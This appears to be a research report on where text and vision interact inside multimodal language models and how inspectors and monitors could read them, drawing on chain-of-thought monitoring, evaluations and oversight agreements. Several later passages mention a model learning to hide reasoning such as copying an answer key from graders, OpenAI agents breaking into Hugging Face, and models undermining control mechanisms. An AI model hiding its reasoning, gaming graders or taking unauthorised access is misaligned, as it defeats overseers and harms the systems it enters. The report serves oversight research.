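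### A single token in Chameleon

Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Gate*, found that text and image activations are further apart in Chameleon than in LLaVA-OneVision, even though Chameleon shares its weights between text and images. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The similarity between text and image vectors stayed below 0.10 in every layer of Chameleon, while in LLaVA-OneVision it rose from 0.2 in the early layers to 0.5 in the last ones. When they grouped the vectors into clusters, every cluster in Chameleon contained only one modality.

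The researchers then looked for how information from the picture reaches the text tokens. Chameleon places a marker token right after each picture. Between layers 2 and 6, this token received 40% to 50% of the attention from text tokens to the image part of the prompt. In LLaVA-OneVision, the equivalent token never received more than about 20%.

Attention alone doesn't show that a token matters. The last token of the picture itself received between 66% and 86% of the attention in Chameleon's later layers but contained almost no information about what the picture showed. The marker token contained that information, and blocking attention to it lowered caption quality more than blocking attention to all the ordinary image tokens. Patching in the marker token from another picture changed what Chameleon wrote. The same edit had no such effect in LLaVA, where the information is spread over many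 image tokens.

An inspector therefore has a narrower point to watch in Chameleon than in LLaVA, despite the shared weights. Emu3, another model trained from scratch to produce both text and images, has a similar gate. The tests mostly concern the general content of a picture, such as which animal it shows. A single vector may be enough to represent "zebra" but not the heights of twenty bars in a chart, so other tokens may matter more for that kind of detail.

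### Adapter models and native models compared

In *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs* (multimodal large language models), Zhu and Wu (2026) compared three adapter models with three they call native. The adapter models are Cambrian and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT. The native models, SOLO, EVE and SAIL, learn to process pictures inside the main network.

Zhu and Wu used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare the image vectors in each layer with those at the start of the backbone. In the adapter models, the vectors stayed close to their starting state in the early layers and changed later, while in the native models they changed much earlier. Zhu and Wu conclude that native models fuse text and images earlier.

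They also measured how image tokens spread their attention over the text in layers 8 to 15, using normalised entropy:

entropy = −Σ p log p / log n

Here p is the share of attention each of the n text tokens receives. The score is 1 if attention is spread evenly and 0 if it all goes to one token. Four tokens with shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 score about 0.12. Median scores were between 0.046 and 0.192 for the adapter models, 0.301 for SOLO and 0.497 for EVE. Zhu and Wu left SAIL out because its design restricts this kind of attention. Image tokens in models like LLaVA attend only to earlier text, so the measure may reflect an opening instruction more than a question.

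To test whether these patterns matter, Zhu and Wu masked the text tokens where attention was concentrated and asked the models whether particular objects were in a picture. Scores fell by 42.9 to 50.1 points for the adapter models, 31.2 for EVE and 34.8 for SOLO. Zhu and Wu reported no run with randomly chosen words masked, so part of the drop may come from losing any words at all.

In a second intervention, they added random noise to the activations in either the early or the late layers:

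| Model | Type | Score without noise | Drop, noise in layers 0–7 | Drop, noise in layers 16–32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT (Vicuna) | Adapter | 66.5 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Mistral) | Adapter | 66.5 | 13.1 | 19.5 |
| Cambrian | Adapter | 75.9 | 8.9 | 17.9 |
| SAIL | Native | 70.1 | 20.6 | 11.5 |
| EVE | Native | 52.3 | 22.4 | 13.7 |
| SOLO | Native | 67.7 | 24.1 | 10.9 |

The study's strongest evidence is that the reversal is consistent across all six models. But the two groups also differ in training data and method, and Zhu and Wu accept that a fully controlled comparison isn't feasible. The noise test also can't distinguish between fusion and perception. A native model has no separate image encoder, so its early layers have to process the image themselves. Noise in those layers would disrupt image perception even if no text information had reached the image tokens yet.

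### The implicit encoder in Gemma 4 12B

*Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) directly tested when text and images start to affect each other in Gemma 4 12B (48 layers) and Inkling-Small (42 layers).

They first kept one input the same and changed the others. For sound, they paired each of 1,000 speech recordings with a neutral sentence and a plain gradient image. They then replaced the sentence with an instruction to transcribe the speech or identify the emotion, or replaced the gradient with a photograph. In Gemma, the CKA between the sound activations before and after the change stayed well above 0.9 until layer 12, then declined gradually.

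For images, Harwath and colleagues compared 797 photographs without captions to the same photographs with matching or mismatched captions. Gemma's CKA stayed close to 1 until layer 12 and then fell quickly. They call the early layers, which process each modality much as a separate encoder would, an implicit encoder.

These scores have the weaknesses described earlier. The instructions were the same for every recording, so CKA would miss any shift that an instruction caused equally in all recordings. For mismatched captions, Harwath and colleagues averaged each photograph's activations over 60 captions, which would cancel much of any one caption's effect.

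The results of their second experiment are much harder to explain in other ways. It uses OmniBench, a set of 1,142 multiple-choice questions that require both a picture and a sound recording. Harwath and colleagues passed the question, the picture and the sound through the model in three separate runs, with padding in place of the missing inputs. At a chosen layer, they combined the three sets of activations and ran the rest of the model normally, so no modality could affect another before that layer.

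| | Gemma 4 12B | Inkling-Small |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with everything processed together | 40.4% | 43.8% |
| Latest merge layer with roughly unchanged accuracy | About 12 of 48 | About 12 of 42 |
| Accuracy with the latest merges | 25% (same as guessing) | About 37% |

On this test, Gemma can therefore do without any exchange between text and vision in the first quarter of its layers. The evidence is less precise than it looks, because both models start less than 20 points above guessing and a score near 40% on 1,142 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The result might also be different for questions about small print, where knowing what to look for could help the model read.

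### Inkling-Small keeps the connection elsewhere

Inkling-Small's sound activations barely responded to changes in the text or picture until the last layer, and its image activations became only slightly sensitive to the other inputs after layer 10. This seems to conflict with the finding that accuracy dropped when the merge came after layer 12, since processing the modalities separately shouldn't reduce accuracy if they never affect each other.

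Harwath and colleagues found a likely explanation in the boundary tokens, which mark where one modality ends and another begins. They compared Inkling-Small's activations when it processed the modalities together and separately. Activations for the image, sound and question tokens were similar at every depth, but those for the boundary tokens diverged sharply after layer 12. The model seems to store much of its cross-modal information in the boundary tokens, an arrangement that resembles the gate in Chameleon.

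So far the only evidence for this is a similarity score. Blocking attention to the boundary tokens, as Serra and colleagues did in Chameleon, would show whether Inkling-Small depends on them. The inspector would also need to block Inkling's short convolutions at those positions.

### What the implicit encoder can do

Gemma's early layers make a mediocre vision encoder. Harwath and colleagues tested the image activations from layer 10, the best of the first twelve layers, on ten datasets for classifying or grouping images. The activations' average score was 58.4, compared with 73.6 for a small version of SigLIP 2. The gap was small on satellite photographs (83.2 against 86.4) and large on pet breeds (53.7 against 92.9).

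Gemma processes speech in a familiar order. Its representations most resemble basic acoustic measurements at layer 3, speech sounds at layer 8 and words at layer 9. Information about the meaning of whole sentences increases from layer 10. An inspector could use this sequence to choose which layer to read, for instance to check whether Gemma had processed a spoken number as "fifteen" or "fifty".

She could also work with a smaller copy. Harwath and colleagues trained separate networks to reproduce what the first twelve layers do with sound. A network with 200 million parameters, about 7% as many as the original layers, matched them on most speech tests, though its word error rate was 12.0%, compared with 9.6% for the original. This suggests that processing sound uses only a small part of these layers' capacity. The copy would be easier to study, but it may produce similar results in a different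 way, so she would have to confirm any finding in Gemma itself.

The same weights process text, images and sound, so she can't remove the implicit encoder and leave a language model behind. But she can keep the image and text separate while the model runs by passing the chart and the question through the first twelve layers separately. The image activations at layer 12 then contain nothing from the question, and the text activations contain nothing from the chart. LLaVA's encoder guarantees only the first of these.

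### Early fusion or late fusion?

Zhu and Wu found that native models fuse the modalities earlier, while Harwath and colleagues found that two encoder-free models keep them apart at first. Both measurements could be right, because the two studies used CKA to compare different things.

Zhu and Wu compared each layer with the start of the backbone, so their score falls when the image vectors change for any reason. Harwath and colleagues compared the same layer under different surroundings, so their score falls only when the surroundings affect the vectors. A network that used twelve layers to turn pixels into edges and then objects, without using the text, would show early change on the first measure and none on the second. LLaVA's image vectors change less at first because CLIP has already done this processing. The noise results fit the same explanation.

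Depth accounts for some of the rest. Layer 12 of 48 is a quarter of the way through Gemma, equivalent to layer 8 of 32 in Zhu and Wu's models. Their attention figures start at layer 8, so they don't show what happens earlier.

Other differences between the models could also affect when fusion happens. In Gemma, five of every six layers let a token attend only to nearby tokens, so among the first twelve layers only the sixth and twelfth connect the whole sequence. That could delay fusion, though in a short prompt the image and text may be close enough to interact anyway. The case for early fusion in native models will remain weak until someone runs Harwath and colleagues' separate-processing test on SOLO and EVE, which would settle whether those models fuse earlier.

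### The case for sharing

A disadvantage of separation is that an inspector may have to learn to interpret two sets of internal representations. In 2024 Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on activations from a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of directions, called features, and describes each activation as a sum of a few of them. The autoencoders were trained only on text, but many of their features also responded to pictures. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it.

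This would be very useful for monitoring, because an inspector who found a feature for a dangerous subject by studying text could use it to detect the same subject in an uploaded picture. In a model that kept pictures and words strictly apart, she would have to find the picture version separately and show that the two correspond.

Later work on open models supports the idea that text and images share concepts. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) describes generating images to match a model's internal representation of a word. For many concepts, the images were recognisable from layer 1 onwards, whereas earlier studies found alignment only in the middle or late layers. This is consistent with Gemma's late merging, because two parts of a network can use the same direction for "dog" without exchanging information about the dog in a particular picture.

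Anthropic's own follow-up is narrower than its title suggests. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied drawings made of typed characters or written as SVG code, and asked readers to treat the work as preliminary. Willison (2025), in *Visual Features Across Modalities*, quotes their finding that one feature responds to eyes in both kinds of drawing and in prose. The finding adds little about photographs because all of these inputs are text.

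A shared feature may also reveal less than it seems to. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique of the 2024 work, points out that most of the time the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, the input has nothing to do with the bridge. Researchers named it after the examples that activate it most strongly. A monitor built on such a feature could raise many false alarms, and even if it worked reliably on text, it might not on pictures.

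Chameleon's text and image vectors are nearly at right angles, so shared weights don't automatically produce shared features either. But that comparison uses cosine similarity, which can miss shared content. In Qwen3-VL, Kachko and colleagues matched photographs to pictures of their written names 14.9% of the time using raw activations and 48.6% using positions within their neighbourhoods. Claude 3 Sonnet's architecture is private, so no one outside Anthropic can say which design choices produced its shared features.

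A shared feature helps the inspector detect a concept in any modality, but it also makes the concept's source harder to trace than separate features would. If the feature for a bridge is active, she can't tell from that alone whether the model recognised a bridge in the photograph, read the word on a sign or took it from the user's question.

### How each design does on the inspection tasks

The entries for Llama 3.2 Vision follow from its wiring, since none of the experiments on named models above includes a cross-attention design.

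| Design | Where she can read the picture | Removing the picture's influence | Separating perception from reasoning errors | Text-only version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention (Llama 3.2 Vision) | Encoder output | Exact on the activations, by leaving out the added layers | Untested | The original language model |
| Adapter (LLaVA family) | Encoder output and image values in the backbone | Has to happen in early layers | Partly possible when the task is to compare pictures | The language model it started from, before retraining |
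| Image codes (Chameleon) | The codes and the marker after the picture | Blocking the marker removes much of it | Untested | None |
| Encoder-free (Gemma 4 12B) | Image activations up to about layer 12 | No single point to block | Untested | None |
| Encoder-free (Inkling-Small) | Image activations at most depths | Boundary tokens are the likeliest place, but untested | Untested | None |

Models with separate feed-forward layers for text and images have no row because none of the models named above has them.

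An encoder can't receive the question unless a developer rewires the model, so an inspector can rely on that separation in every version. Chameleon's gate and the implicit encoder in Gemma's twelve layers are products of training, and further training can undo them. Serra and colleagues removed the gate from native models by fine-tuning them to pass visual information through many image tokens. An inspector who relied on either would have to repeat the measurements after every update.

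## Why labs chose these designs, and whether inspection could be a reason

An inspector can rely on a separation between text and vision only if the developer built it in, so it matters why developers choose the designs they do. Their published reasons concern performance, cost and product features:

| Reason | Developer and date | Statement | Effect on separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusing trained parts | DeepMind, 2022 | Flamingo connects strong pretrained vision and language models | Kept the parts separate |
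| Protecting text performance | Meta, July 2024 | With Llama 3's text weights frozen, adding vision can't affect text-only tasks | Kept the language model intact |
| New product features | OpenAI, May 2024 | GPT-4o can process tone of voice and produce laughter | Merged three models into one |
| Latency | Google, mid-2026 | Separate encoders slow the model down | Removed the encoders |
| Memory | Google, mid-2026 | Gemma 4 12B runs on a laptop with 16 GB of memory | Removed the encoders |
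| Simpler training | Google DeepMind, mid-2026 | Developers can fine-tune the whole of Gemma 4 12B in one pass | Removed the encoders |

Google DeepMind and Meta have given the same reasons for opposite designs. Google DeepMind gives simpler training as an advantage of removing encoders, while Meta gave it as a reason for keeping vision separate in Llama 3. Both companies also wanted to save computation when the model is in use. These reasons aren't arguments against separation in general, because which design is simpler to train or needs less computation depends on the product.

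The papers on Flamingo, LLaVA and Llama 3 don't give inspection as a reason for separating text and vision, and neither do the launch posts for GPT-4o, Llama 4, Gemma 4 12B and Thinking Machines Lab's interaction model. A lab may have given that reason elsewhere, or had it without publishing it. The closest example is MOSAIC, which is a research model and not a product. Chowdhury and colleagues used its separate slices to measure each modality's contribution.

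### Why competition might leave no room for separation

Live voice and video give developers a strong commercial reason to merge everything into one model. VentureBeat describes a one-to-two-second delay as the main source of friction in voice-based customer service. In Thinking Machines Lab's own tests, its interaction model responded in conversation after 0.40 seconds, compared with 0.57 for the fastest rival. On FD-bench V1.5, which tests how a model handles interruptions and background speech, it scored 77.8 and the next best model scored 54.3.

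Thinking Machines Lab's explanation draws on "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use more computation eventually beat systems built on human knowledge. Most live voice products use a separate component, far less capable than the model itself, to detect when the user has stopped speaking. If a user says "tell me when I've written a bug in my code", such a product stays silent when the bug appears on screen because it waits for speech before replying. The company expects a model that learns its own timing to improve as it grows.

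This argument is about the components that manage a conversation, and it applies much less well to vision encoders. Kimi K3's encoder learned from data along with the backbone, so it isn't a hand-written rule that would become outdated as models grow. The test scores don't isolate the encoder's effect either, since the rival models differ in many other ways. On questions that people asked aloud during a video, the interaction model scored 54.0, below Qwen 3.5 Omni at 59.0 and GPT-realtime-2.0 at 57.5.

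Thinking Machines Lab also kept a hand-designed division. It says its larger models are still too slow for live conversation, and the interaction model passes harder tasks to a second model in the background. Competition evidently doesn't eliminate divisions that make the product better.

Serving is a more direct problem for encoders. The interaction model takes in new sound and video every 200 milliseconds, and Thinking Machines Lab found that existing software had too much overhead for so many small requests. It had to write software that keeps each conversation in the GPU's memory and adds to it. An encoder would be another network to run on every chunk. If it took 30 milliseconds per picture, it would take up 15% of every cycle in a live conversation, compared with 1.5% of the wait for a user who uploads one chart and gets an answer in two seconds.

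Learned allocation also tends to outperform divisions that researchers choose by hand. Tong and colleagues found this when they compared learned routing with a fixed split between text and images. A lab that fixed the split to help inspectors could therefore fall behind a competitor that used learned routing.

### What separation would cost a lab

However, the evidence suggests that a lab can keep some separation without losing performance, and may even improve it. In the 2026 experiments, separate feed-forward layers gave better results than shared ones. Brown and colleagues' larger encoder-free models needed about three times as much training computation to match models with an encoder, and Thinking Machines Lab went back to an encoder in Inkling 2 Small.

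But the separation these designs already provide is mostly a separation of weights, and an inspector often needs the information itself to be isolated. Split feed-forward layers don't isolate it, and an encoder does so only up to its interface with the language model. Keeping the original language model recoverable would help her more, but it can lower a model's scores, as it did when NVLM's language model was frozen. Saving a copy of the model before image training begins is an easier substitute, at least when the model has vision-only weights.

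A design that improves training can also make the model need more memory in use. Splitting the feed-forward layers in Tong and colleagues' model added 0.8 billion parameters but no computation per token. At two bytes each, those parameters take up another 1.6 GB of memory. Training loss doesn't measure this increase, which matters to a company that has to fit the model on a phone.

How much an encoder's memory use matters depends on the size of the model. At one byte per parameter, Gemma 4 12B takes up about 12 GB of a 16 GB laptop's memory, which leaves 4 GB for everything else. The vision encoder from the larger Gemma 4 models and the audio encoder from the smaller ones have 855 million parameters in total, so adding both would take up more than a fifth of that 4 GB. In a model as large as Kimi K3, the encoder's share of memory is negligible.

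The competitive argument is therefore strong for live conversation and small devices, but weak for a large model that answers questions about uploaded files, because an encoder adds little to its memory use or response time.

If Chen and colleagues' extrapolation is right, encoder-free models will catch up as they grow, and labs that keep a separate encoder for performance will have no commercial reason to keep it in their largest models. Inspection alone would then have to justify keeping it, so it matters whether developers have ever given something up to make a model that people can understand.

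### Readable reasoning

The closest precedent concerns text. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers use automated monitors to check it for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why the transformer architecture makes this useful. While a model computes one token, information can only move upwards through the layers, so a 50-layer model can apply at most 50 layers of processing in a row. If it writes 100 tokens and reads each one back, it can apply up to 5,000 layers in a row. On a hard enough problem, some of the reasoning has to pass through the written text.

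A developer could lose this by adopting an architecture that does its extended reasoning in vectors without writing any of it down. Researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper, signing as individuals. They suggest only that developers "might consider" whether to go ahead with such an architecture, and should record the decision in the system card if they deploy the model.

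A lab can consider readability in a design decision only if it can measure it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measures the readability of chains of thought by having a language model score their legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. A lab considering a separate vision component would need a comparable score for how much the component helps an inspector.

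OpenAI reports in *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more computation to produce its answer, and OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax". Describing the tax does not commit OpenAI to using the extra computation in its products.

OpenAI does recommend that developers give up the model's reasoning as a source of feedback in training. On 28 September 2026 it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives guidelines for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see the model's reasoning. If a grader penalised the sentence "I'll copy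 the answer key", the model might learn to leave out the sentence and copy the key anyway. Hiding the reasoning from the grader prevents this.

OpenAI has not always kept to this rule. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the safety organisation Redwood Research, notes that graders read the reasoning during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

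The precedent is weakest on architecture, the part most relevant to separating text and vision. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers think OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes. In November, he and his colleagues published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which finds that some architectural changes improve a model's reasoning without a chain of thought. They expect monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent.

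OpenAI added monitorability results to the system cards of several older models and released many of its tests for other developers to use. This set a precedent for measuring and disclosing a loss of readability, though a lab would set a much stronger one if it turned down a more capable architecture to avoid that loss.

Readable reasoning also had an advantage that modality separation lacks. Labs adopted chains of thought because doing so made models more capable, and they got readability without anyone having to argue for it.

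### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI researchers have also built models solely to understand them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they removed every part of the model the task didn't need and counted the connections in the circuit that remained. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with a similar training loss.

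One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model does this with a circuit of nine connections. An early feed-forward layer computes two values at the opening mark. The first detects any quotation mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines which closing mark the model chooses.

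Understanding a circuit in this way lets researchers predict how the model will behave. In another task, the model has to tell whether a list is nested inside another list, and its circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close the list wrongly. The model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

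A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely to reach the frontier. They suggest building readable models up to about the level of GPT-3, or training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one on a narrow subject such as deception, so that researchers can use the sparse model to study the ordinary one.

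*Weight-sparse transformers* is thus a precedent in research for making sacrifices to get a more legible model. A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that researchers can explain many of the remaining weights one at a time, which they can't do in ordinary models. Separating text from vision requires a far smaller sacrifice but brings no comparable gain, because the network on each side of the division is as hard to read as before.

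### Models that are interpretable by design

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that an explanation built after training can't be completely faithful to the model, because a completely faithful one would equal the model, making the original unnecessary. If the explanation is wrong a tenth of the time, a user doesn't know when to trust it.

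Rudin also rejects the idea that interpretable models must be less accurate. On structured data with meaningful features, such as a defendant's age and number of previous offences, simple models often do as well as complicated ones. That evidence doesn't easily apply to a bar chart, where a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin does describe image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with learned examples and are about as accurate as ordinary networks. But sorting pictures of birds into species is a much narrower task than answering open-ended questions about them.

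Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models, has taken up the same argument. It released a model in February 2026 with *Steerling-8B* (2026) and described the method in June in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). Just before the model predicts a word, it rebuilds its internal vector as a sum of three parts:

vector = labelled concepts + concepts the model discovered + remainder

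The labels come from a library of more than 33,000 concepts, such as "Mediterranean cuisine", which Guide Labs used to annotate the training data. The final step is linear, so a word's score is the exact sum of the contributions from each part. If the labelled concepts contribute 2.0, the discovered ones 0.5 and the remainder 0.3, the score is 2.8, and an inspector can list the concepts responsible for most of it.

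Guide Labs trained models with and without this step over a thousandfold range of computation, and reports that the step raised the loss by the same small amount at every size. If this holds for much larger models, a lab could make part of its model readable while reducing performance only modestly. But the benchmark results are mixed. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven tests, while LLaMA2 7B and LLaDA 8B, each trained with about twice as much computation, averaged 48.2 and 61.8. These figures are also Guide Labs' own, and the model is small.

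A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The concepts do affect the score, because the final step is linear. But the layers below that step are an ordinary transformer, and the sum doesn't explain why they activated a particular concept. "Mediterranean cuisine" might be active for reasons that have little to do with its label.

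### Analysing shared models after training

One argument for analyzing models after training is that researchers can study whichever model is best without persuading its developer to change the design. They can also revise their methods as they learn what to look for, whereas the architecture is fixed before training starts. Where text and images share features, as in Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers can use what they learned from text to monitor images.

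Rudin's objection applies to a simplified copy of a model, or to a classifier that predicts what an activation means. It applies less to activation patching, which changes the original model and measures what happens, so the inspector doesn't have to trust a copy. The inspector still has to choose what to patch and interpret the result correctly.

OpenAI already uses a substantial amount of computation to read the internals of ordinary models. After its agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026, it expanded a system of classifiers that examine a model's activations at every token it generates. The classifiers pass possible cases of data theft or unauthorised access to automated investigators. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the system adds an estimated 20% to the computation it monitors.

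That figure isn't directly comparable with the 3% that an encoder added to training time in Brown and colleagues' test, but it makes it hard to argue that a safety-minded lab could never accept the extra training time. The bigger obstacle is probably the lack of evidence for a benefit. The classifiers look for specific kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's existing models, while a lab considering a separated design has no comparable evidence that the design would catch something they miss.

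### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the architecture, the number of parameters, the modalities, and the main design choices with the reasons for them. They must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, but they don't have to publish it. A developer could comply whether or not its model has an encoder. A lab that removed an encoder might have to write down why, but the Act doesn't require it to have considered inspection.

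The code of practice that accompanies the Act comes a little closer to treating legibility as valuable. Its examples of changes developers should report to the AI Office include a chain of thought becoming less legible to people. Again, this encourages developers to disclose the change, and it applies to written reasoning, not the structure of the network.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the EU Act or California's frontier AI law, and sets out how the company assesses and reduces severe risks. An inspectable design could make this assessment easier, but a company can do it with any architecture.

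### Outside assessors

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says their staff can receive saved versions of models, source code and training data, depending on the evaluation. With that access, an assessor could find out whether a closed model has a vision encoder, and whether OpenAI kept a copy from before it trained the model on images.

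The terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect its intellectual property. This exception could easily cover details of an unpublished architecture.

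Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the closest thing to an incentive for legible models. Apollo will investigate whether models try to undermine the mechanisms that keep them aligned or under control, and whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. A model that could hide this reasoning would presumably get a worse report. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. The arrangement gives OpenAI a reputational reason to keep a model's reasoning detectable, but it doesn't give OpenAI a reason to keep the model's text and vision separate.

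Goodfire's work could create a more practical reason. Its researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models during training runs to help find and fix problems, mainly for OpenAI's own staff. If they found they could fix errors in reading charts much faster when the model had a separate encoder, OpenAI would have a reason to keep the encoder even without outside pressure.

Safety cases might also come to favour an inspectable design. In its September guidelines, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. If a company had to show that it would notice instructions hidden in a picture taking control of an agent, an adapter design would let it place a monitor at the interface, which all the image information passes through. It would still need evidence that the monitor could recognise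 the instructions, because the backbone also helps interpret the image. With an encoder-free model, it would first have to work out which layers to monitor. As The Indian Express describes them, the guidelines cover training data, graders, sandboxes, records and live monitoring, and leave the choice of architecture to the developer.
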